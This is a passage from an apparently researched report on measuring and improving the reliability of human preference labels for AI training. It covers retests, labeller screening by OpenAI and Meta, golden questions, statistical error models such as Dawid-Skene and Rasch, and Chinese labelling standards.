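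The recommended minimum is 15 to 20 repeats per labeller. With paired choices, 20 repeats are enough to catch most guessers, since a guesser would match 15 or more of their earlier answers only about 2% of the time. But 20 are too few to rank the other labellers, because someone who matches 15 of 20 could have a true rate from about 53% to 89%. If repeats also affect pay, labellers have an incentive to remember their earlier answers.

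### Retests on paired choices

PRISM and PluriHarms both use ratings, and people may be more or less consistent when they choose between two responses instead. A labeller in a harsh mood would rate both responses lower, so the mood wouldn't change which one they choose, and the same is true of a labeller who is always harsh. But when two responses are almost equally good, a shift of one or two points in how the labeller judges one of them could reverse the choice.

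*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair came from a model with access to personal information about the participant, and the other came from the same model without it. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

When participants compared the same two responses a second time, they preferred the same one 68.0% of the time. If they had first called it "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). If they had called it "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%). We would expect weak preferences to change more often, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference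 to a tie, which is a smaller change than a reversal.

Participants failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences after three days. They were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences, both of which should have favoured consistency. In response, the researchers used only the "much better" choices to build and test their reward model, which removes many unstable labels but also leaves out close comparisons.

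Abercrombie and colleagues ran a longer retest on other kinds of labels. Sixteen people labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They judged whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether a phrase referred to something (anaphora). The last column of the table is the rate at which people disagreed with themselves divided by the rate at which they disagreed with others.

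| Task | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% | 77% |

Overall, two people labelling the same item gave different labels 33.3% of the time, and one person labelling the same item twice gave different labels 25.8% of the time. About three-quarters of the disagreement between people could therefore have arisen even if they all shared the same views. Steady differences between people mattered most in entailment, which researchers usually regard as one of the more objective tasks.

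The 74.2% self-agreement rate probably understates how consistent people are on ordinary texts, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items that earlier labellers had disagreed about. Removing a few bad labellers would not have raised the rate much, since every labeller's rate was between 67.5% and 81.5%.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to diagnose individual items by checking whether labellers agree with themselves and with each other. If people agree with themselves but not with others, they probably have different views. If they agree with neither, the item may be ambiguous or the labelling careless. The idea is sensible, but their own test did not support it. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these classifications had no significant relationship with the agreement figures. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with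 kappas from .02 to .47, so their classifications may have been too unreliable for a fair test.

### Consistent mistakes

A labeller who always prefers the longer response can pass all three checks, because the same response will still be longer a week later, with the two responses swapped on screen, or under a reworded question. A labeller with an unusual idea of what "helpful" means can also pass them.

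AI judges show that a labeller can be consistent without being accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three language models judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, and compared the verdicts with reference answers. The models often changed their verdicts when they judged the same summaries again. Switching off the randomness in their output, so that each model always gave the same verdict, did not make them more accurate. The least accurate model scored 58.4%, compared with an average of 59.1% when its answers could vary, and the most accurate scored 79.2%, compared with 79.4%. Taking the majority of three varying answers raised these scores to 61.4% and 80.6%.

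*From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model was more consistent than people when both judged the same research papers twice, but warned that a model can repeat the same bias on every run.

People can even be consistent about a preference that someone else gave them. Wu adapted the secret swaps from earlier experiments in which people chose between faces. Most people in those experiments did not notice the swap, but it influenced their later choices, and some of them later preferred the face they had originally turned down. A retest after the swap could therefore have recorded a stable preference that the experimenters had created.

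## Testing, certifying and monitoring labellers

A developer can also check labellers' answers against an answer key. Companies test applicants this way before hiring them, and later mix questions with known answers into the work to see whether labellers are still reading carefully. Unlike agreement figures and retests, a key lets the developer mark an individual answer wrong. But when nobody can establish which response is better, the answer in the key is itself someone's judgement.

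### How OpenAI and Meta tested applicants

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early OpenAI project in which Scale supplied the labels. The researchers gave Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. Many pairs were similar and had no clear right answer, so people often disagreed. This made it hard for Scale to check its labellers' work.

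Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale and Upwork to label data for InstructGPT, and tested the applicants themselves. Applicants had to flag text that might upset people, such as toxic, violent or political content, and rank several responses to the same prompt. The researchers compared the applicants' answers on both tasks with their own. Applicants also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored each response from 1 to 7.

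The pass marks were 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 for the written responses. Ouyang and colleagues treated these as soft limits and used their judgement to make the final choice. They wanted a team that could recognise sensitive content for many groups, but they could not legally hire by demographic group, so they also asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise it.

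A pass mark of 75% is high for a ranking test. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. If the test pairs were as hard as those, a researcher graded against a colleague's answers would have been more likely to fail than to pass.

Meta set four tests for the people who labelled data for its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the tasks and pass marks.

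| Test | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80%, and 4 out of 5 for writing |
| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
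| 4 | Writing responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

Meta based the answer key for the third test on answers from members of its team. Applicants had to match the key on at least 27 of the 31 questions, or 87%. Someone who agreed with the team on 73% of such questions in the long run would pass about 5% of the time, while someone who agreed on 90% would pass about 81% of the time. So either the questions were clearer than ordinary comparisons, or Meta was selecting people who thought unusually like its team. Meta could have found out which by giving the test to employees who had not helped write the key.

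Meta also had content managers review the finished work. They approved an item if it fitted the conversation, followed the prompt, contained no writing errors and broke no safety rules. These criteria suit written answers, which a reviewer can correct, but they help little in checking preference labels, which may be wrong without any visible mistake.

### High accuracy with low agreement

According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), OpenAI published no further information about hiring or screening labellers for GPT-4 and its successors. More recent accounts of quality control tend to come from research projects. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon study of whether AI judges favour their own responses, gives one of the more detailed accounts. For comparison with the AI judges, three people from a trained in-house team rated each of more than 5,000 responses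 on six qualities, including helpfulness and completeness.

Amazon tested the raters by altering some responses to make them worse on a particular quality. It removed raters who repeatedly failed to notice, and had others redo their work. A separate team with more expertise and training also rated 210 of the responses as a "gold" standard. The ordinary raters' accuracy against this standard averaged 91%, and was above 84% on every quality.

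Agreement between the ordinary raters looks much worse, with an average alpha of .28. Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute this to skewed scores, noting that all three raters agreed 81% of the time. The same skew also makes 91% accuracy less impressive. If the expert team gave the top score to 90% of responses, a rater who gave every response the top score without reading it would be 90% accurate. Anyone setting a pass mark should first calculate the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

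### Essay raters

Examination boards that employ thousands of people to mark essays have a more settled system for checking their raters. New raters study the scoring guide, then mark essays that senior raters have already scored. Their scores must be close enough to the senior raters' scores before they can start. Boards repeat the exercise to catch raters whose standards have drifted.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, contrast essay raters with the people who label data for AI. Many essay raters do this work as a career, and some research has found few large differences in harshness among them. AI companies often hire labellers through crowdsourcing sites or bring in specialists for short projects. These groups may be smaller, less well trained and less motivated, so a few unusual raters can have more influence on the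 results.

Trained labellers can still disagree. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters gave to summaries for OpenAI. On summaries that at least two people scored, weighted kappa ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for factual accuracy. These values are low partly because most raters gave so many top scores. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, and one mostly used the middle of the scale.

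This does not show that the training failed, because there was no untrained group for comparison. The evidence from essay marking has a similar weakness, since career raters differ from crowdworkers in experience and pay as well as training. InstructGPT's unscreened labellers agreed with one another more often than the screened ones, but OpenAI did not assign people to the two groups at random. A developer could run a better test by training a random half of its new labellers and comparing the two halves on pairs neither had seen.

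An essay rater who learns to match the board's scores does what the board wants, because the board decides what its top mark means. Whether a labeller should learn to match a developer's researchers depends on which of Coyne's three roles the labeller has.

### China's rules on labellers

In China, companies that offer public AI services must examine their labellers, retrain and reassess them regularly, and suspend or remove them when necessary. These requirements come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Companies set the examination themselves, but it must cover the labelling rules, the software, data security and the ability to recognise safety risks. Companies must also give labellers enough time for each task, and nobody may both label and review in the same task.

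The document supports China's binding 2023 regulations, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* links the document's part on labelling to Article 8 of those measures. Companies that register a service with the authorities should assess it against TC260's requirements and submit a report.

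GB/T 45654, a national standard with similar requirements, took effect on 1 November 2025. It allows only people who pass an assessment to label data (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The assessment must now also cover relevant laws, but the clauses on managing labellers no longer mention giving them enough time. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research group that translated the standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts.

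A companion standard deals only with labelling. The draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), explicitly covers people who rate or rank several responses to the same prompt for reinforcement learning. It would require them to pass an assessment after training, and their employer to keep a record of it. The final version, GB/T 45674 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity technology*, 2025), also took effect in November 2025. It is a recommended standard, and its chapter on labellers covers safety training, task assignment and staff management.

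These rules define safety so broadly that criticism of Communist Party rule counts as unsafe. A labeller who thinks such criticism is harmless has to set that view aside to pass, so the test measures whether people can apply the state's definition. Under the draft labelling standard, an arbitrator also makes the final decision when labellers disagree. This is a sensible way to correct a factual mistake, but if labellers disagree because the public does, it removes that disagreement from the data.

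### Who writes the answer key

The most reliable answer keys come from errors that the developer has planted. For example, the developer can copy the lawyer's correct answer about the lease, which says that clause 31 overrides clause 14, and change the copy to say the reverse. The developer then knows which version is worse without asking anyone to judge them. Amazon's altered responses worked the same way. A labeller who passes can spot this sort of error, though planted errors may be easier to notice than errors that models make themselves. The test also doesn't show which of two accurate answers the labeller would prefer, or why.

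For many qualities, it is harder to make a response clearly worse on purpose, so developers ask experts for the answer key instead. The result then depends on which experts they ask. In Jafari and colleagues' study, Expert A gave 170 responses a 4 for boundaries. If those ratings had been the key, Expert C, also a certified psychiatrist, would have matched it on at most seven responses.

A developer can make a test's answer key more defensible by keeping only questions on which the experts agree, but the test will then contain none of the cases that divide them. An applicant could score 100% and still be unreliable on the responses where the developer most needs help.

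Company policy can provide an answer key for questions that experts cannot settle, because the company has the authority to decide how its product should behave. It can also change that policy. While collecting training labels for InstructGPT, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If one response in a pair was more helpful and the other safer, the right answer could therefore change from one stage to the next. A test based on the current policy is a good check on labellers whose job is to apply it.

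A test that marks answers about values against a key is a bad way to choose labellers who are supposed to represent the public. Suppose a test has 40 questions, ten of them about values, and the key gives the answers that 60% of the public would choose. An applicant who disagrees with the key on all ten but gets everything else right scores 75%. With a pass mark of 80%, which Meta used for its second test, no applicant who thinks this way can pass. The labellers who are hired will be nearly unanimous on questions that split the public 60–40, and the developer may take their high agreement as a sign of quality.

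The same difficulty also arises when a developer evaluates the finished model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to have Scale's labellers judge a model that learned from Scale's labels. A good result would show that the model had learned to please the labellers, but not that their judgements matched what the researchers cared about.

### Golden questions

A labeller who passes an entry test may still be careless by the five-hundredth pair. Many companies and survey researchers therefore mix golden questions, whose answers are confidently known, in with the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good golden question needs a clear answer and must look like the rest of the work. A careful labeller may get a question wrong if its answer is unclear, and a careless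 one can concentrate on a question that stands out and rush through the others.

Liu, Cai and colleagues find suitable pairs cheaply by selecting those on which an existing reward model is most confident. They suggest that human experts check the selection. On most of six preference datasets, the model matched more than 90% of the recorded labels for the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

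The experts' check is important because the reward model may have learned from its training labels to favour longer responses. The key would then penalise labellers who correctly chose a shorter response. High agreement with the six datasets doesn't rule this out, since their labellers may also have favoured longer responses, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the datasets.

The researchers tested their method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a site that finds participants for studies. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. One golden question began with a request for a cheap way to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention. For half the participants, the golden questions also included an instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. Anyone who answered both golden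 questions correctly earned a bonus worth half the basic fee.

| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who got both right | People who got at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary in appearance | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction added | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that golden questions identify good labellers better when they look like the other questions. That is plausible, but the experiment is too small to show it. The gaps differ by about 4 points, less than a third of a question per person. With 45 people in each half, the standard error of that difference would be at least about 5 points, so chance could easily have produced a difference of this size.

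The seven other pairs also had fairly clear answers. To be able to measure accuracy, the researchers had kept only pairs for which a reward model gave a probability above 90% to the response preferred in the original dataset. The experiment therefore suggests that people who do well on some clear questions also do well on others, but it gives no evidence about how they do on close ones.

Two golden questions are also too few to judge an individual labeller. A labeller who guesses will get both right a quarter of the time. A labeller who is right 95% of the time will miss at least one, and lose the bonus, about 10% of the time. With 20 golden questions and a pass mark of 16, fewer than 1% of guessers would pass.

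Adding more golden questions helps less if labellers adjust their effort to the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues model a company that pays a bonus to anyone who scores above a threshold. A labeller whose effort was fixed comfortably above the required standard would almost never fail a long test through bad luck. But a labeller who can adjust their effort can relax until their work is only just good enough. Their chance of failing falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, so going from 25 to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred, because labellers may find ways to cheat if there are too few.

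### Checking against an expert or against the labeller

Golden questions are no use for close pairs, but a company can have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the labeller agrees. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, explains why this may reveal very little.

In their model, a labeller is careful with probability c and otherwise tosses a coin. Let p be the probability that a careful labeller chooses response A, which depends on how opinion is divided. The labeller then chooses A with probability cp + (1 − c)/2, which is the same as 1/2 + c(p − 1/2). If an expert chooses A with probability q, then

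agreement with the expert = 1/2 + 2c(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

When opinion is evenly split, p is 1/2 and the second term disappears, so the labeller and the expert agree half the time no matter how much of the text the labeller reads.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose giving labellers some of the same pairs twice. A labeller who tosses a coin will repeat an earlier choice half the time. A careful one should usually repeat it, even if other people would choose differently. Let d be the probability that a careful labeller's second answer is no better than a coin toss. Then

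agreement with oneself = 1/2 + c(1 − d)/2

This formula doesn't contain p, so divided opinion among labellers doesn't affect it. The table below compares the two checks, assuming that the expert's opinions are divided in the same way as everyone else's and that d is 0.2. The last two columns give the number of pairs needed to keep the chance of a wrong verdict to 5% in each direction.

| Check | Agreement if always careful | If careful 80% of the time | Pairs needed to tell an always careful labeller from a guesser | Pairs needed to tell an always careful labeller from one who is careful 80% of the time |
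|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, opinion split 90–10 | 82% | 76% | 23 | About 440 |
| Expert, opinion split 60–40 | 52% | 51.6% | About 6,800 | About 170,000 |
| Expert, opinion split 50–50 | 50% | 50% | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Repeated pairs | 90% | 82% | 13 | About 200 |

Real datasets contain both clear and close pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that for three of the four datasets they examined, an expert would have to check at least 100 to 500 pairs per labeller to keep errors reasonably low. If each labeller produces 1,000 labels a week and a company wants weekly checks, it might as well pay the experts to do the labelling, but it would then need a way to check their work.

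The advantage of repeats depends on d being small, which the researchers assume. In the three-day retest described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice 68% of the time, so c(1 − d) is 0.36. They may have been careful on every pair but often uncertain, with d at 0.64, or they may have had firm opinions but been careful only 36% of the time. Both cases give the same repeat rate, so a company has to estimate d separately, for instance from people it has watched working carefully. If the participants were always careful, repeats would be more informative than an expert only for pairs on which fewer than 80% of people prefer the same response.

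When a pair splits opinion 50–50, showing it to labellers again helps distinguish careful labellers from guessers if half of people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. But if everyone finds the responses about equally good, careful labellers will repeat their choice only about half the time, just like guessers.

Another assumption of the model is that careless labellers choose at random. A labeller who wants to save effort could instead pick the longer response every time, which takes only a glance and gives the same answer on every repeat. With d at 0.2, careful labellers match their earlier answers 90% of the time and this labeller matches 100% of the time, so a bonus for consistency would reward this labeller more than the careful ones.

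Golden questions can catch a labeller who always picks the longer response if they include pairs in which the shorter one is clearly better, such as a correct answer and a padded copy with an error added. But a labeller who reads carefully when one response looks clearly wrong, and otherwise picks the longer one, can pass these questions and also give the same answers when close pairs are shown again. The developer can count how often this labeller picks the longer response in close pairs, but even a rate of 95% would not show whether the labeller had stopped reading or really prefers longer answers.

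## Estimating labeller error with statistical models

Golden questions and expert checks both require someone to supply the right answers. Statisticians can also estimate each labeller's accuracy using only the pattern of which labellers agree with each other.

### Three labellers and no answer key

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge which response is better in the same 1,000 pairs. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carla 70%, but the developer doesn't know this and can see only how often they agree. Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 74% of pairs (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Ana and Carla agree on 66%, and Ben and Carla on 62%.

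Those three agreement rates are enough to recover the accuracies. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, derive a formula for a worker's error rate. In terms of accuracy, with q for an agreement rate, it becomes:

Ana's accuracy = 1/2 + √[(q(Ana, Ben) − 1/2) × (q(Ana, Carla) − 1/2) / (2 × (q(Ben, Carla) − 1/2))]

This gives 1/2 + √[(.24 × .16) / (2 × .12)], or .9, for Ana. The same formula with the names swapped gives .8 for Ben and .7 for Carla. Ana's estimate is highest because she agrees with each of her colleagues more often than they agree with each other.

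Estimating error without an answer key takes more data. The standard error of Ana's estimate is about .025 with 1,000 pairs and about .08 with 100. Marking her against a key would give a standard error of .03 with 100 pairs, so the method without a key needs about seven times as many pairs for the same precision. When labellers work on different pairs, *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) recommends repeating the calculation for each person with several pairs of colleagues and combining the results.

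*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) had already described a more general method, designed for errors in patients' medical records. The model has a confusion matrix for each labeller, a table that gives the probability of every possible answer for every possible true answer. For paired choices, one entry might be the probability that Ben calls a tie when A is better.

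To fill in these tables, a computer starts with provisional answers, such as majority votes, and calculates how often each labeller departs from them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to labellers who seem accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Ana chooses the left-hand response, while Ben and Carla choose the right-hand one. If the left-hand response is better, the probability of these votes is .9 × .2 × .3, or .054. If the right-hand response is better, the probability is .1 × .8 × .7, or .056. The two responses are therefore almost equally likely to be the better one, even though the right-hand response won the vote two to one.

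This weighting helps when labellers differ a lot in accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with 12 labellers, two of whom did no better than guessing. The Dawid-Skene method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the correct answers than majority voting. Without those two labellers, its advantage was about three points.

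### What the method assumes

Joglekar and colleagues assume that no labeller is wrong more than half the time, so their formula gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% for Ana, Ben and Carla. Without that assumption, the accuracies could also be 10%, 20% and 30%, because the three would agree equally often in either case.

These models also assume that a correct answer exists. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption when applying the Dawid-Skene method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It describes the "latent true preference" as a way of combining labels that isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer. But it also uses this preference to score labellers' reliability, so labellers can get lower scores for having unusual tastes.

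Suppose half the pairs have a factual answer, which everyone gets right 90% of the time. The other half compare a blunt response with a gentle one. Sixty per cent of labellers choose the blunt response 90% of the time, and the rest choose the gentle one just as often. The method will tend to treat the blunt response as correct. A labeller who prefers gentle answers will then appear to be right on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, of pairs, the same as someone guessing at random. Their labels will get almost no weight, even on the factual pairs, where they are as accurate as everyone else.

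The assumption is safer for narrow questions. Coyne describes how DeepMind asked labellers whether responses broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". People can disagree about borderline cases, but these questions have clearer right answers than a choice between two tones of voice.

Huang and colleagues estimated an average reliability of .646 for MultiPref's 227 labellers and .617 for HelpSteer2's. A labeller's reliability is their estimated accuracy averaged over three kinds of pair (A better, B better and tied), which differs from the percentage of labels they got right. Someone who always chose the better response but never called a tie would score only .667. Most of the very low scores in MultiPref belonged to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

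The HelpSteer2 dataset doesn't identify its labellers, so the researchers treated the labels listed first for each pair as one labeller's, the labels listed second as another's, and so on. Each score therefore describes a position in the list rather than a person. The scores range from .479 to .699, which the researchers take as evidence that labellers differ even in small, curated teams. But not every pair had a fourth or fifth label, so the scores may differ partly because the positions cover different pairs.

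The method also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues left the tied pairs out of training. On benchmarks that use AI judges, the resulting models mostly did better than models trained on majority votes. The filtering may be useful, but the results don't show that the method found the correct answers.

### When labellers share a mistake

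The method also assumes that labellers err independently, so that if Ana gets a pair wrong, Ben is no more likely to get it wrong too. Joglekar and colleagues found this was false in all three of their real datasets, because some tasks were harder for everyone. Their confidence intervals were still fairly accurate. But people are unlikely to share a strong bias on some of the questions they used, such as whether two photographs showed the same athlete. In one dataset they also took the majority's answer as correct, so errors that most people shared were not counted.

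Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are as accurate as before on 70% of their pairs. On the other 30%, the worse response is longer, and because all three prefer longer responses, they choose it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time respectively. Their true accuracies fall to 66%, 62% and 58%. Their agreement rates are still 74%, 66% and 62%, because on the misleading pairs any two of them agree on the wrong response as often as they previously agreed on the right one. The formula therefore still gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

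If the responses are in random positions, every combination of the three votes is as common as before, so no test of how well the model fits could reveal the problem. Adding more labellers with the same taste wouldn't reveal it either.

The estimates can mislead even more if one labeller doesn't share the mistake. Suppose Carla ignores length and is right on 70% of all pairs. She would then agree with Ana on 56.4% of pairs and with Ben on 54.8%.

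| Labeller | Misled by length? | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 66% | 90% |
| Ben | Yes | 62% | 80% |
| Carla | No | 70% | 58% |

A company that dismissed the labeller with the lowest estimate would lose its most accurate one.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive test to compare them with. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence overestimated the share of sick patients these two tests caught, by a median of 9 percentage points and in some cases by almost 40. Standard checks of fit identified the right pair in only 10% to 12% of cases and wrongly flagged the other two tests in about 50%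 to 65%.

Analysts can add a term for shared errors, but the data may not be sufficient to estimate it. With three labellers, all three agreement rates are needed to estimate the three accuracies, so there is no information left to estimate another term. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that their own extra term left too little information for a unique answer.

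Another extension, called GLAD, allows some items to be harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula:

probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the labeller's ability and β is how easy the item is. A negative β would describe a misleading pair, on which able labellers do worse than chance. But if most labellers choose the longer response, the model fits the labels equally well whether β is positive and the longer response is better, or β is negative and the shorter one is better, so the labels can't show whether labellers share an error.

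AI judges share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items with known answers. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. *JABER* (2026) proposes treating whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a bias as two separate unknowns, so that agreement alone isn't enough to show that a label is correct.

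Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if errors can depend on each other in any way, the labels are compatible with any true rate from 0 to 100%. Narrowing that range requires information from outside the labels, and they show how much a separate check on accuracy can help. They wrote about AI labels, but the proof also applies to human labels.

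Suppose most labellers prefer the longer response on 70% of pairs, and a developer wants to know how often the longer response is better. Experts check a sample and establish that the majority chooses the longer response at least 90% of the time when it is better, and the shorter response at least 80% of the time when it is better. The true rate must then be between (.70 + .80 − 1)/.80, or 62.5%, and .70/.90, or about 78%. These bounds hold even if the labellers copy or resemble one another, but they require the experts to be right.

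### Correcting for harsh raters

When raters give scores, educational testers correct for differences in harshness with the many-facet Rasch model, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied to OpenAI's summarisation ratings. It concerns the choice between neighbouring scores, such as a 6 and a 5 on a seven-point scale:

ln(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

| Term | Meaning | Example |
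|---|---|---|
| θ | Quality of the summary | 2.0 |
| δ | Difficulty of scoring well on this criterion, such as coherence | 0.5 |
| ρ | Harshness of the rater | 1.0 |
| τ | This rater's threshold for giving score k instead of k − 1 | 0.5 |

In the example, the terms add up to 0, so the rater is equally likely to give a 6 or a 5. For a rater with a harshness of 0 and the same threshold, the total would be 1, and a 6 would be e, or about 2.7, times as likely as a 5. The thresholds show how each rater uses the scale. A rater who mostly gives middle scores has a high threshold for reaching the top score and a low one for leaving the bottom score.

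OpenAI's 15 raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on four criteria. The summaries came from 19 sources, including models and human writers. The raters' weighted kappas were only .31 to .50. In the Rasch analysis, Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly harsh, while Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient. Rater 10 stood out most, and used mainly the middle of the scale.

The adjustment changed which model ranked best. T5 had the highest average score of the models, followed by one that OpenAI had trained on news summaries. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both, and above the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent how the models compare.

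Raters' harshness can't be the whole explanation, because one of the human-feedback models had already moved from third place to second in a simpler Rasch model with no terms for raters.

### Separate fits and a common scale

The new ranking also depends on comparing estimates from 19 separate analyses, one for each source of summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a single analysis that included the source as a term, but the data could not support it.

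Estimates from separate Rasch analyses may not share a common scale. Adding 1 to every summary's quality and every rater's harshness leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the zero point, for example by setting the raters' average harshness to 0.

Suppose two models both have a true quality of 1.0. The first model's two raters have harshness values of 0 and 1, and the second model's have −1 and 0. If each model is analysed separately, with its raters' average harshness set to 0, the first model's estimated quality is 0.5 and the second's is 1.5. The second model appears better only because its raters were more lenient, which is the error adjusting for harshness was supposed to remove.

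Most of OpenAI's raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so harsh raters would have lowered every model's average by a similar amount, with little effect on the raw ranking. It is therefore hard to see how harshness alone could have caused such a large change. Differences in how raters used the scale may have contributed, but each analysis had only about 330 ratings from which to estimate the harshness and thresholds of up to 15 people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fairly call their results a proof of concept.

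Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, handle this problem more carefully. They compared people's ratings of hate speech with those of language models, and explain that positions on two separately fitted scales can't be compared directly. They therefore shifted one scale until a question that both groups had answered had the same position on both. In another analysis, they fixed the comments and questions at the values estimated from people's ratings, and estimated only the models' harshness and thresholds.

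Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, also fitted people's and AI judges' ratings separately, to test whether the two groups found the same judgements difficult. They then checked their main result with one combined analysis. The rank correlation between the groups' difficulty estimates was .09 with separate analyses and .10 with the combined one, so their conclusion that the groups differed did not depend on the separate scales.

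Rasch models can also reveal problems that agreement figures miss. On a question about whether comments called for violence, Sachdeva and Boudol's nine language models had a Krippendorff's alpha of .758. But the estimated thresholds between answers were out of order, which suggests that the language models weren't using the answers as evenly graded steps from mild to severe.

### What remains in a paired choice

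As noted earlier, a labeller's harshness doesn't affect a choice between two responses. In the terms of the Rasch model, it cancels:

(θ_A − ρ) − (θ_B − ρ) = θ_A − θ_B

This is the gap between scores in the Bradley-Terry model, so correcting for harshness would not improve a dataset of paired choices.

Other errors remain. If s is 1 when response A is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and L is a response's length in hundreds of words, we can write

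ln(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B) = θ_A − θ_B + πs + λ(L_A − L_B)

Here π is the labeller's preference for the response on the left, and λ is the weight they give to length beyond what the extra words contribute. If two responses are equally good and equally long, a labeller with a π of 0.5 will choose the one on the left 62% of the time. Randomising which response appears on the left prevents this habit from favouring one model over another and lets the developer measure it, but the habit still adds random error to the labels.

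Carelessness pulls every probability towards 50%, but a developer can estimate how common it is with golden questions.

Error from length bias is harder to estimate. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla give length weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 per hundred words. Their choices would be exactly the same if the weights were 0.2, 0 and −0.2 and every response's quality were 0.7 higher per hundred words. The labels can therefore show that Ana cares more about length than Carla does, but not how much of the group's average preference for length is a mistake.

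### Testing for a single shared answer

Anthropologists often ask a community questions without knowing its answers or which members know most. Cultural consensus theory, which A. Kimball Romney and colleagues introduced in 1986, tests whether one set of answers can account for everyone's responses. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) describes the theory as setting out the conditions under which agreement can indicate knowledge.

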